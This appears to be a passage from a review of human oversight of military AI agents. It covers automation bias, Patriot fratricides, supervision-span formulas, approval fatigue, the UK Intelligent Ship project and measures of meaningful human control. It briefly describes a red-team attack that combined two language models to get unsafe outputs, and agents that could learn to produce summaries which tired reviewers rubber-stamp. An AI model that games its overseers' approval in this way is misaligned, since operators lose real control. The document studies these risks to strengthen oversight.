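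The main exception comes from nuclear power. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning report that licensed crews in a full plant simulator became more aware as automation increased, and handled faults no worse. They concluded that the lumberjack effect may not apply to experts doing complex work. In reply, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the plant's valves failed while the software that helped the crews kept working. Working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the study doesn't show how crews would cope if the software gave wrong instructions. In the awareness test, crews had to identify which readings were important, not what the readings were, and there were only eight crews in each condition. The crews' own ratings were also consistent with the lumberjack effect. These objections leave open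 whether the effect applies to expert crews, but they don't establish that experts are affected as students are.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking other information. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the automation did not report it (an error of omission).

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how an automated aid affects people's monitoring of a simulated aircraft. All the students in the study had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. The gap suggests that ordinary inattention doesn't explain most of the misses. When the aid recommended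 an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes a survey experiment on a military decision, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. This design separates people whom the advice misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the survey varied how thoroughly that source was said to have been trained. Participants who knew nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. An introductory briefing on AI could therefore make a crew more trusting without making it any better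 at spotting mistakes. However, the results may not apply to trained crews, because the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

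In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board of inquiry found the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad, because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had also concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a direct link to the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited,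 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a January 2005 report that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attack for which the Army had designed the system. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed within range of a battery, software that mistook one in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false missile labels as true ones. The board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

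Automation bias explains only part of what happened. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, while the Patriot crew had no transponder signal, poor communications and a minute to decide. Giving the crew more control would not have helped much unless they also had other information to check the label against.

### The intervention window in seconds

The intervention window must be long enough for the operator to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. A designer who measures only how quickly people press the stop button has tested only the last of these steps.

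Suppose an officer supervises several drones, and the agent flying one of them turns it towards a neighbouring state's airspace 6 km away. At 50 metres per second, the drone will cross the border in 120 seconds. It needs 20 seconds to turn round, so the officer's order must reach it within 100 seconds of the wrong turn.

| Activity | What it involves here | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The officer looks at each drone once every 90 seconds | 45 seconds on average |
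| Understanding | The officer compares the new course with the orders and the map | 25 seconds |
| Deciding | The officer chooses between turning back and holding position | 10 seconds |
| Acting | The officer selects the drone and sends the order | 10 seconds |

The total averages 90 seconds, which leaves 10 to spare. But the officer is too late whenever noticing takes more than 55 seconds, which will happen 39% of the time if the wrong turn is equally likely at any point between two looks. A delay like the 12 seconds that Griffiths and colleagues found would use up the average margin.

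An alarm might cut the time the officer takes to notice to 5 seconds and the total to 50. If the drone flew twice as fast, though, it would reach the border in 60 seconds, leaving the officer only 40 seconds for a task that takes 50. The officer could not veto the route in time, so the flight controller would have to block it automatically.

Richard and colleagues cite studies of remote supervision in which the time available was among the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than their experience. They also warn that when agents delegate to one another, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. People have less time to take over if the first sign of failure appears in a log that nobody reads, and less still if the last agent in the chain acts within seconds.

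### Calculating the span of supervision

Noticing takes longest in the example because the officer has other drones to watch. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other robotics researchers at Brigham Young University developed a formula for how many machines one person can handle. It uses *neglect time*, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to standard.

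While one agent works unattended, the operator can attend to others in turn. The number of others that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first agent gives

agents per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If each agent can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can manage 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 agents. Each of the five gets 30 seconds of attention in a 150-second cycle.

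This is an upper limit, because the operator of five agents has no spare time. It also assumes that the agents need attention one after another. If all five needed it at once, the last would wait 120 seconds, which is longer than the officer had to stop the drone.

Mary Cummings, then at MIT, and a co-author added waiting time to the formula in 2008. An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another agent, is still working out the situation, or has not noticed that the agent needs help. If waiting adds 30 seconds, waiting and interaction together take 60 seconds of each agent's cycle, and the estimate becomes 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3. In their simulations of drone control, including waiting time reduced the estimates by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators losing track of the situation.

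Experiments with small groups of vehicles give figures of the same order. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) cites earlier work in which a second vehicle improved performance but operators struggled with three or more. In another study it cites, the workload of a person controlling four vehicles was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission. In the paper's own experiment, 41 people each used four simulated drones to photograph soldiers and had to classify the soldiers as friends or enemies. Participants did better when the drones proposed a classification for them to approve or veto than when they classified everyone unaided. More automation can therefore make it easier to supervise four vehicles during routine work, but it carries the risk to recovery that the meta-analysis found.

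### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme seems to contradict all these estimates. In field exercises that ended in 2021, one commander supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground vehicles and drones in a mock town. Researchers led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. It was often close to the overload threshold and sometimes exceeded it for only a few minutes at a time, but the commander completed the missions.

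With 30 seconds of interaction per robot, the formula would allow 100 robots only if each could work alone for 99 × 30 seconds, or about 50 minutes. The commander avoided this requirement by directing robots in groups. A single play, such as surrounding a building, set dozens of vehicles moving, and the software decided which vehicle went where. In the formula, 100 robots in five groups therefore count more like five agents than 100.

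OFFSET therefore shows that one person can direct a large swarm, but not that one person can check what each member is doing. This may not matter if the swarm is searching a building, because other robots can cover for one that gets stuck. If every robot carried a weapon, one robot's mistake could kill someone, and the commander would have no better chance of catching it than an officer supervising 100 separate drones. The ratio of one person to 100 vehicles also leaves out the people needed to launch, recharge and collect the vehicles. Richard and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which oversight still became worse when one person monitored several machines under time pressure or on a cluttered display.

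Planning agents built on language models fit the formula poorly because their interaction time depends on their neglect time. The longer such an agent works alone, the more there is to review. Suppose an officer needs 15 seconds to check each minute of the agent's work. After two minutes the review takes 30 seconds, and the formula gives five agents. After an hour the review takes 15 minutes, and the formula still gives five. Agents that can work alone for longer therefore don't increase the number one person can properly supervise unless their work also becomes quicker to check.

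### Approval as a routine

When an agent works faster than its operator can review, the operator usually speeds up. Suppose an agent reassigns units as their status changes and sends an officer a proposal every 20 seconds, while a proper check takes a minute. After ten minutes the officer has checked ten proposals and 20 are waiting. The officer can either let the queue grow or cut each check to 20 seconds. Richard and colleagues describe a similar system, in which the agent's rate of output determines the officer's workload. The workload is heaviest, and the time to intervene shortest, when the fighting is most intense.

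*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls what happens next "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper draws mainly on civil work, especially programming. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

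Richard and colleagues point out that the approval rate rises both when an agent becomes more reliable and when operators start approving out of habit, so a high rate is ambiguous. They therefore recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who review an agent's work stop practising the skills they need to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted. The agent could then get worse too, because developers who treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. This argument is plausible, but it rests on other people's findings, many of them about writing, chatbots or medicine, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents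 as they did to search engines, and reply that users evaluate what a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they have to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. Their case for approval fatigue is stronger than their case for lasting harm to skill, because the pace of work tires reviewers even if their skills are intact.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea in a flight simulation. Participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. While a crew has manual control, it loses any advantage the automation gives, which is acceptable on a quiet watch but not under attack.

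Another option is to leave one important step with the person permanently. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release weapons than when the computer did everything. This agrees with the meta-analysis, which found the greatest harm where automation chose the action. But someone who makes the final decision on 200 targets an hour is again approving them as a matter of routine.

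A system can also make people think before they see its advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021 with 199 people, some of whom had to decide first or wait before the AI's answer appeared. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who got the advice with an explanation, but they liked the designs least. If the extra step adds 15 seconds to a 30-second interaction, the person in the earlier example can supervise only three agents instead of five. Designers would have to reserve it for the few decisions that justify the delay, and it is unsuitable for a 30-second missile engagement.

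Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and ordering a break or retraining when the reviewer misses too many. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors give reviewers something to find when a reliable agent makes few errors of its own. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each planted error straight afterwards should reduce that problem. In a weapon system, the software must also be able to withdraw the error before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well without paying more attention.

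Breaks and rotation need more staff. They also conflict with another of Bainbridge's observations, that a newcomer needs 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the situation. If officers rotate every half hour because attention lasts no longer than that, they will spend most of each rest period preparing for the next turn. A display that summarises recent changes can shorten this preparation.

The remaining option is to slow the agent down. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An agent that reassigns units could send its proposals in batches every ten minutes, except in emergencies. This gives up some of the speed the armed forces want from agents. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response that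 doesn't depend on an operator. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

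## When several agents in one system disagree or pass on errors

A single agent can work too fast for its operator to check, and using several on one ship adds another difficulty because their plans depend on one another. A route that keeps the ship clear of traffic may leave a weapon without a view of its target, and one wrong damage report can spoil every plan that relies on it. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a project called Intelligent Ship to study how to combine agents and officers. The project aimed to improve decisions rather than cut crews.

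### The Intelligent Ship project

Phase 1 ended in November 2020 and produced a first set of agents and a network for testing them together. Shephard's *DASA doles out funding for Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2021) reports that suppliers including CGI and Rolls-Royce received £3 million for Phase 2. They connected the agents and tried them with naval officers, finishing in March 2022. In *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* (2023), a record of suppliers' questions, officials conceded that much of the work so far had been "designed by accident and opportunity". Dstl had chosen agents from whatever suppliers offered, and the officers' roles copied existing ones.

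Phase 3 therefore started with the officers, and its call for bids, DASA's *The Intelligent Ship* (2023), offered up to £1.7 million to design their roles and the agents together. It suggested focusing on air defence, with scenarios demanding enough to make the agents disagree.

Tate, Purvis and colleagues describe the test network in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*. An agent that needs information sends its request to the network, which chooses another agent to answer it and converts the data into a common format. Engineers can then replace one navigation agent with another without rewriting the rest. The network can also hold an agent's output until a person approves it.

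Suppliers developed ten agents for Phase 2, and Dstl added a threat-response agent from another programme. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes them all, including the four in this table.

| Agent | What it does | What other agents need from it |
|---|---|---|
| TACNAV (navigation) | Plans routes that obey the collision regulations, and can also allow for firing arcs | The ship's heading and speed |
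| ACE (power) | Manages engines and electricity, for example to save fuel or reduce noise | How much speed and power are available |
| IBIS (damage) | Ranks repairs after a hit and estimates how long they will take | Which equipment will work, and when |
| SYCOIEA (threat response) | Assesses threats and recommends responses, which an officer can accept or veto | Where the weapons have to point |

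After the ship is hit, all four agents work with a warfare officer and the engineering officer. The damage agent predicts what the ship will still be able to do, which limits what the other agents can sensibly propose. Rolls-Royce designed ACE for ships that run themselves, and Mansor (2022) explores running it with operators more involved in its decisions.

The agents' developers worried that the network had no single source for the mission's priorities. Some agents had to infer those priorities from the captain's general aim or from the state of damage control. Two agents could therefore infer different priorities and disagree, even if each reasoned correctly from its own.

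### A conflict over one turn

Tate and Cooke outline a typical conflict in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*. The ship needs a safe heading and a weapon needs a line of sight, while the available power limits both.

Suppose a frigate is heading east (090°) at 18 knots. A tanker three nautical miles east and two south of it is heading north at 12 knots, so the ships will collide in ten minutes. A hostile drone is approaching on a bearing of 170°, almost due south. The frigate has a laser that could destroy the drone, but the ship's superstructure blocks the beam within 50° of the bow.

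- The navigation agent has to keep the frigate at least 1.5 miles from the tanker. At 18 knots, this means turning right to 128° or more.
- The weapons agent needs a clear view of the drone, so the frigate can turn no further right than 170° − 50° = 120°.
- The power agent reports that the generators cannot run the laser at speeds above 12 knots.

No heading works at 18 knots. But if the frigate slows to 12 knots, the tanker will be further north by the time the frigate reaches its track, so a turn to 117° is enough. Any heading from 117° to 120° then satisfies all three agents (ignoring the time the ship takes to turn and slow down).

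The navigation agent would have no reason to propose this, because slowing down does not improve its own plan. If each agent submits only its preferred plan, the system has to reject at least one of them and may never find a solution that suits all three. Agents should therefore share their limits too. If a hit had knocked out a generator, the other agents could use the damage agent's repair estimate to decide whether to count on the laser.

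Sometimes no heading satisfies both agents. Suppose the drone is approaching from 160° instead, and the frigate must keep to at least 12 knots because of a submarine warning. The weapons agent now needs a heading of 110° or less, while the navigation agent still needs at least 117°. Turning to 110° would reduce the safety margin around the tanker from 1.5 miles to 1.3, but at 117° or more the laser would stay blocked.

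### Rules, scores and learned choices

*Arbitration* means resolving conflicts between agents' proposals in a way that people can understand. Tate and Cooke's options for doing this include fixed rules, optimisation and reinforcement learning.

A *fixed rule* might give the 1.5-mile margin priority over every weapon. The frigate would turn to 117° and the laser would not fire. The computer applies the rule at once, and the officer can read it. But the rule treats a pass at 1.3 miles the same as a near miss, and its authors may not have considered an incoming drone.

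*Optimisation* gives each option a score and picks the best. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 100 points for each mile of lost safety margin and 50 points for a blocked laser. A heading of 110° loses 0.2 miles of margin, for a penalty of 20 points, while 117° keeps the margin but blocks the laser, for a penalty of 50, so the system picks 110°. It would pick 117° only if the penalty for lost margin were more than 250 points per mile. An officer can follow this if the display shows what would be lost with each option, but somebody still has to decide how large the penalty per mile should be.

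In *reinforcement learning*, an arbitrator makes many choices in simulation and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Phase 2's arbitrator, CIAO, used this method to settle conflicts between the navigation and threat-response agents. The reward contains the same sort of value judgment as the points, but an officer cannot see how the trained arbitrator weighed the margin against the laser in a particular case. To find out, the officer would have to change the situation and see whether the choice changed, and there is no time for that when a drone is approaching.

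| Method | Speed during operations | How well an officer can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Very fast | Well, if the rules are few and the display names the one that applied |
| Optimisation | Fast for a few headings and speeds, slower with many ships and weapons | Fairly well, if the display shows the options and their costs |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually fast, after long training | Poorly, without a separate explanation |

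These ratings are based on how the methods work. Tate and Cooke considered which method would suit which decision but report no trial comparing them. They also list Bayesian methods, which update an earlier belief as evidence arrives. These would help when agents disagree about a fact, such as whether the drone is hostile, but would not settle how much safety margin to give up for a shot.

Tate and Cooke suggest arbitrating in layers, so that one arbitrator chooses between two navigation agents and a higher one then ranks the results against limits such as power. This divides the problem, but it can lose good options. If the lower arbitrator sends up only the best route at 18 knots, the higher one cannot consider the solution at 12 knots. It would be safer to send up several options, with the reasons for rejecting the others.

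For the frigate, a mixture of fixed rules, optimisation and human choice seems best. Fixed rules can exclude options that would cause a collision, and optimisation can find and score the remaining options. When every option breaks a limit, the system can show the officer the two least bad ones, with a default in case the officer does not answer in time.

### What the military advisers' trials found

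Phase 2 included four evaluations in a simulated operations room. Dstl's military advisers, who were serving Royal Navy officers, took roles such as captain, warfare officer and engineering officer. In the scenario, a hostile state was blockading the English Channel, and the advisers had to plan their entry, gather intelligence, defend the ship against air attack and deal with damage.

The final evaluation had five runs. In some, each agent advised its own officer, and the officers passed information to one another. In others, the agents also exchanged information directly. After each part of the scenario, the officers rated their workload, their awareness and their trust in the agents.

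The advisers felt less rushed when the agents were connected, and perhaps under less mental strain, particularly during air defence and damage control. They generally spoke to one another less. But they rated their own awareness lower in the planning and intelligence phases, and connecting the agents also seemed to reduce their trust. Tate and colleagues suggest that officers may lose awareness when they no longer develop the plan themselves, which agrees with Endsley and Kiris's findings about people who watch an expert system choose a route.

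These findings are qualitative. The evaluators ran statistical tests on the ratings, but the published accounts describe the effects only as "potentially significant" and don't give their sizes. Cooke and Tate call the results "indicative". The advisers were few, had little training with the agents and never swapped roles. The order of the runs may also have affected the ratings, and Cooke and Tate's account is inconsistent about whether the connected runs came first or last. The awareness scores are the officers' own opinions, whereas a freeze test would have checked what they knew.

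The evaluations did not compare the agents with a normal operations room, because crews know their existing systems too well for a fair test. The results therefore can't show that a ship with these agents would fight better. Most tasks had only one agent, so there were few chances to study two agents giving conflicting answers to the same question.

One agent, Blue Mirror, did produce figures. It tried to predict the ship's next change of course from what an enemy could see, and was right 50% to 90% of the time, depending on how precise the prediction had to be. A ship that follows the collision regulations should be predictable to other traffic, but in combat that predictability helps the enemy. An arbitrator that always settles conflicts between agents the same way could also make the ship easier for an enemy to predict.

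The practical problems are better established, because the engineers saw them happen. Agents from different suppliers handled time, heading and position differently, and the engineers had to improvise fixes. In the first two evaluations, officers kept asking one another aloud whether the software was doing its job, because many background processes gave little confirmation. CGI built a display to monitor these processes, but the servers could not run it alongside the agents in the final evaluation, so nobody tested whether it would have restored the advisers' awareness or trust.

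### A manager for the team

The Phase 2 evaluations led Dstl to propose a human–autonomy team (HAT) manager, another teammate that would keep track of the agents, the people and the work. Tate and Cooke list seven possible functions. The manager could divide tasks between people and agents, help people stay aware of what the agents are doing and keep control of them, and coordinate timing, resources and conflicts. It could also support joint reasoning, adapt the team to new circumstances, apply ethical and policy limits, and give people evidence of how far to trust each agent.

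Suppose a drone attack begins while the engineering officer is dealing with a fire. The manager might send routine power alerts to another officer, tell the navigation agent that the laser now has priority for electricity, and mark the damage agent's forecast as out of date. This would save people several conversations.

The manager would also be another agent for the officers to supervise. Its summary gives an officer one thing to check instead of four if the officer can rely on it, but five if the officer has to verify it. If the manager wrongly treats a warning as routine, the engineering officer may never learn of it. Richard and colleagues point out that when an agent takes over coordination from staff, the checks staff made while talking to one another disappear. The drop in conversation during Phase 2 may therefore have had a drawback as well as a benefit, since some of that talk would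 have exposed mistakes.

Tate and Cooke report no trial of the manager, so its value is unproven. Ordinary software can provide much of the oversight they want from it, by showing which agents are running, which have failed and how old their data are. A status light could show whether an agent is still calculating or has no plan to offer. Tate and Cooke found that officers' trust and awareness suffered when they could not tell which was the case. If designers add a manager, it could at first propose changes to the division of work without making them, and officers should still be able to see each agent's output directly.

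### How separately tested agents fail together

A manager or arbitrator can deal only with conflicts it detects. Richard and colleagues describe four ways agents that passed their own tests can fail as a group. They infer these mostly from how such systems work and from research outside military command, not from failures in a real operations room. The risks are greater when agents built on language models exchange ordinary sentences, because testers cannot specify those messages in advance the way they can specify a fixed data format.

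*Emergent behaviour* is group behaviour that nobody can trace to a single agent. Suppose the frigate has no arbitrator. The navigation agent turns right to avoid the tanker, but the turn blocks the laser, so the weapons agent has the ship turn left again. This brings the ship too close to the tanker, and the navigation agent turns right once more. The ship weaves towards the tanker although each agent is responding correctly, and testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two language models. Each model complied with less than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone, but together they produced unsafe results 43% of the time. The attacker was looking for such a combination, so the figure does not show how often ordinary teams of agents fail.

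Agents can also produce *individually valid outputs that conflict with each other*. In Richard and colleagues' example, a planning system asks separate agents to plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound on its own, but they assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. The supply plan might have a ship refuelling at noon while the strike plan has it 100 miles away. Checking each plan separately cannot reveal this error. One remedy is to make every agent state its assumptions in a common format, so ordinary software can compare them before anyone combines the plans.

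In other cases, *an error looks more reliable as agents pass it on*. Suppose the damage agent estimates a 60% chance that a generator will be running again by 05:40. The power agent lists the generator as "available from 05:40". The planning agent then promises full speed from that time, and the captain receives a plan to reach the tanker by 06:10. The uncertainty is lost at the first hand-over, and each later agent makes the guess look more like a fact. A checking agent at each hand-over could catch a missing or impossible time, but 05:40 is plausible. The plan therefore has to include the original estimate and its uncertainty. Testers can insert a known error at one agent and see how far it spreads and whether anything stops it.

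Finally, *how the agents are connected* can change the result even if the agents stay the same. In the first version of the frigate's conflict, suppose each agent fixes its part of the plan before passing it on. If the navigation agent goes first, it chooses 128° at 18 knots, and the weapons agent finds the laser blocked. If the power agent goes first, it limits the speed to 12 knots, the navigation agent chooses 117°, and the laser has a clear view. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of software framework for connecting agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model. But they also cite a finding that seven out of ten recent coordination methods reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A single successful run is therefore little evidence that one arrangement is better than another.

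## Measuring human control in experiments with people

An officer's approval in the log is weak evidence that the officer controls a ship's autonomous agents. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly criticises the common requirement that an operator merely be "in the kill chain". A useful measure of control should therefore distinguish officers who control the agents from those who only press the button.

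### Tracking and tracing

The two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, come from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a responsible person's way of deciding must respond to reasons and be the person's own. A phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can give someone a way of deciding that isn't theirs.

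*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances, which a record of its actions cannot show. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified them correctly only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

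A frigate's agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it labels fishing boats correctly on every patrol because it has learned to label any slow boat near the coast as a fishing boat. Its log would show no errors until an armed boat approached slowly along the coast. To find the fault, testers would have to change the type of boat while keeping its speed and position the same.

The system must also respond when people's reasons change. If the captain decides that avoiding an incident now matters more than arriving on time, the agent should propose a wider detour. The relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators rather than the operator, and they may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that the commander knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control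 and the commander to be to blame, so a system can be under such control even when its results are bad.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it. The condition fails if no single person has both kinds of understanding, for example when a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. A log would record that the commander approved the mission, but not what the commander believed about the weapon.

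Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that weighing reasons against each other may not identify a single best action. This makes tracking harder to score, because an answer key with one right answer per question would mark some defensible choices as errors. Testers would have to list every acceptable choice, and then they could no longer tell from the choice alone whose preference had decided it.

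### Calvert's nine principles

Engineers have complained for years that these conditions are too abstract to use as design requirements. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make them practical with nine principles drawn from work in defence, automated driving and healthcare. The questions in this table apply the principles to a frigate's planning agent.

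| Principle | A question about the frigate's agent |
|---|---|
| Distinguish close (proximal) from distant (distal) control | Which limits does the officer on watch set, and which did the designers or the navy set earlier? |
| Tracing | Who knows what the agent can't do, is able to act on that knowledge, and will answer for the result? |
| Tracking | Does the plan change when the captain's reasons change? |
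| Look at the whole system | Does the assessment cover the data links, the other agents and the crew? |
| Use the concept for both design and evaluation | Does anyone check the officers' control after the agent enters service? |
| Update at both distances | After a mistake, who changes the software or the training, and what do the officers learn from experience? |
| Involve a broad range of stakeholders | Did officers, engineers and lawyers all help to set the limits? |
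| Define joint human–machine control | Does everyone know which tasks the officer and the agent share, and which they hand back and forth? |
| Provide redundancy | What happens if the officer or the agent fails? |

Calvert orders the people who can exert control by their distance from the machine. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, trainers and the machine's surroundings, and then by regulators, government and society. This helps with tracing because it gives an evaluator a list of people to question. An evaluation that tests only the officer on watch could miss the designer who chose the agent's default.

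The principles are a synthesis of other people's work, and Calvert collected no data to test them. Calvert also concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because somebody has to define the human reasons for each system. One principle is that software can improve control by learning from experience, but this may strengthen tracking and weaken tracing. If an agent changes its behaviour between patrols, it may respond better to the officers' reasons while their understanding of it goes out of date.

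### A hospital with too few beds

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure control directly, dividing it into three components. *Subjective control* is the control people feel they have. *Normative control* is their ability to make the team follow rules from an outside authority, such as medical guidelines or rules of engagement. *Moral control* is their ability to make the team act on their own values, which matters most where the rules give no clear answer.

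The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared that Covid-19 would leave them short of beds. Twenty-one people aged 19 to 47 played a doctor in a simulated emergency unit. All had higher education, and none worked in or studied medicine. They had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients, though participants didn't know how many patients would come. A card described each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, family and job. Participants also had a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines for such a crisis.

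Each participant did the task four times, with a new set of 16 patients each time. They first worked with no agent, and then, in random order, with the three team design patterns that van der Waa and colleagues had drawn up earlier:

- *Advice* (data-driven decision support): the agent showed statistics about earlier patients beside its recommendation.
- *Division* (dynamic task allocation): the participant gave some patients to the agent.
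- *Prior instruction* (supervised autonomy): the agent decided about every patient, using the participant's stated values.

In the division and prior instruction designs, the agent calculated a score for each patient:

score = severity + (age + job + fitness + gender + family) ÷ 5.

Severity was 1, 2 or 3, and each of the other five items lay between −1 and +1. A score of 3 or more meant intensive care, a score from 2 up to 3 meant a ward bed, and anything lower meant treatment at home. If no bed of the right kind was left, the patient got the next lower level of care.

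Van den Bosch and colleagues work through an example in which a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients have the same moderate symptoms and low fitness, so their scores differ only because of the participant's stated values. A single male librarian aged 28 scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and goes home, while a married female nurse aged 62 scores 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and gets a ward bed.

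To measure subjective control, the researchers asked participants to rate four statements about whether they had kept an overview, felt time pressure, made appropriate decisions and distributed care well. They also showed participants four of their patients again and asked how content they were with the decisions. To measure normative control, they had an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judge, for each of the 64 patients, which destinations complied with the guidelines. For moral control, they scored a decision +1 if it agreed with the participant's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated.

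| Measure | No agent | Advice | Division | Prior instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated control | No detectable difference between the four | | | |
| Compliance with guidelines | Lowest | Second highest | Highest | Not detectably different from no agent |
| Moral score (−1 to +1) | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

Across all four conditions, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Full compliance was impossible because there weren't enough beds.

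### Claims and results

Van den Bosch and colleagues report that participants "were able to exercise more control" with advice or division. The compliance figures fit this, but the participants' own ratings of control showed no detectable difference, and neither did their contentment with the decisions. With about 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, so the ratings don't show that control was equal.

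The paper nevertheless concludes that its measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to tell the designs apart. It bases this on ratings of things other than control. Under prior instruction, participants enjoyed the task less, found it less believable and reported less *moral load*, the effort of weighing moral questions. The moral load questionnaire did include one statement close to tracing, "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients". But the researchers averaged it with statements about having to make difficult choices, and scores for those statements would fall anyway once the agent was making the choices.

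The control questionnaire has a similar weakness. None of its four statements is about control, and people may feel no time pressure because the agent is doing everything. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with little or no control over the agent could still agree that care was well distributed.

Compliance has the opposite problem, because a team can comply whether or not the person is in control. An agent programmed with the nurse's answers would comply perfectly whenever there were enough beds, even if the participant were locked out of the room. The division design had the highest compliance, but the agent made some of the decisions itself, so the figure combines its rule-following with the participant's. The agent's rule-following alone can't explain the result, since the same scoring method did worse when the agent handled every patient. The division design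 probably did better because the agent passed difficult cases back to the participant. It alerted the participant when it had to give a patient less care than its first choice, and it handed over patients whose scores were within half a point of each other.

The condition with no agent is evidence against equating compliance with control, because participants made every decision themselves but complied least. They also did this condition first, before they had any practice, so some of the later improvement may have come from experience rather than from the agent.

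People can also break the rules on purpose while in control. For example, when a severely ill but fit patient arrives early, the guidelines prescribe intensive care, but a participant who expects worse cases may choose the ward to save the bed. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants looked ahead like this. The nurse had judged every patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free, so such choices would have counted as violations. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish whether participants used this strategy or whether it worked.

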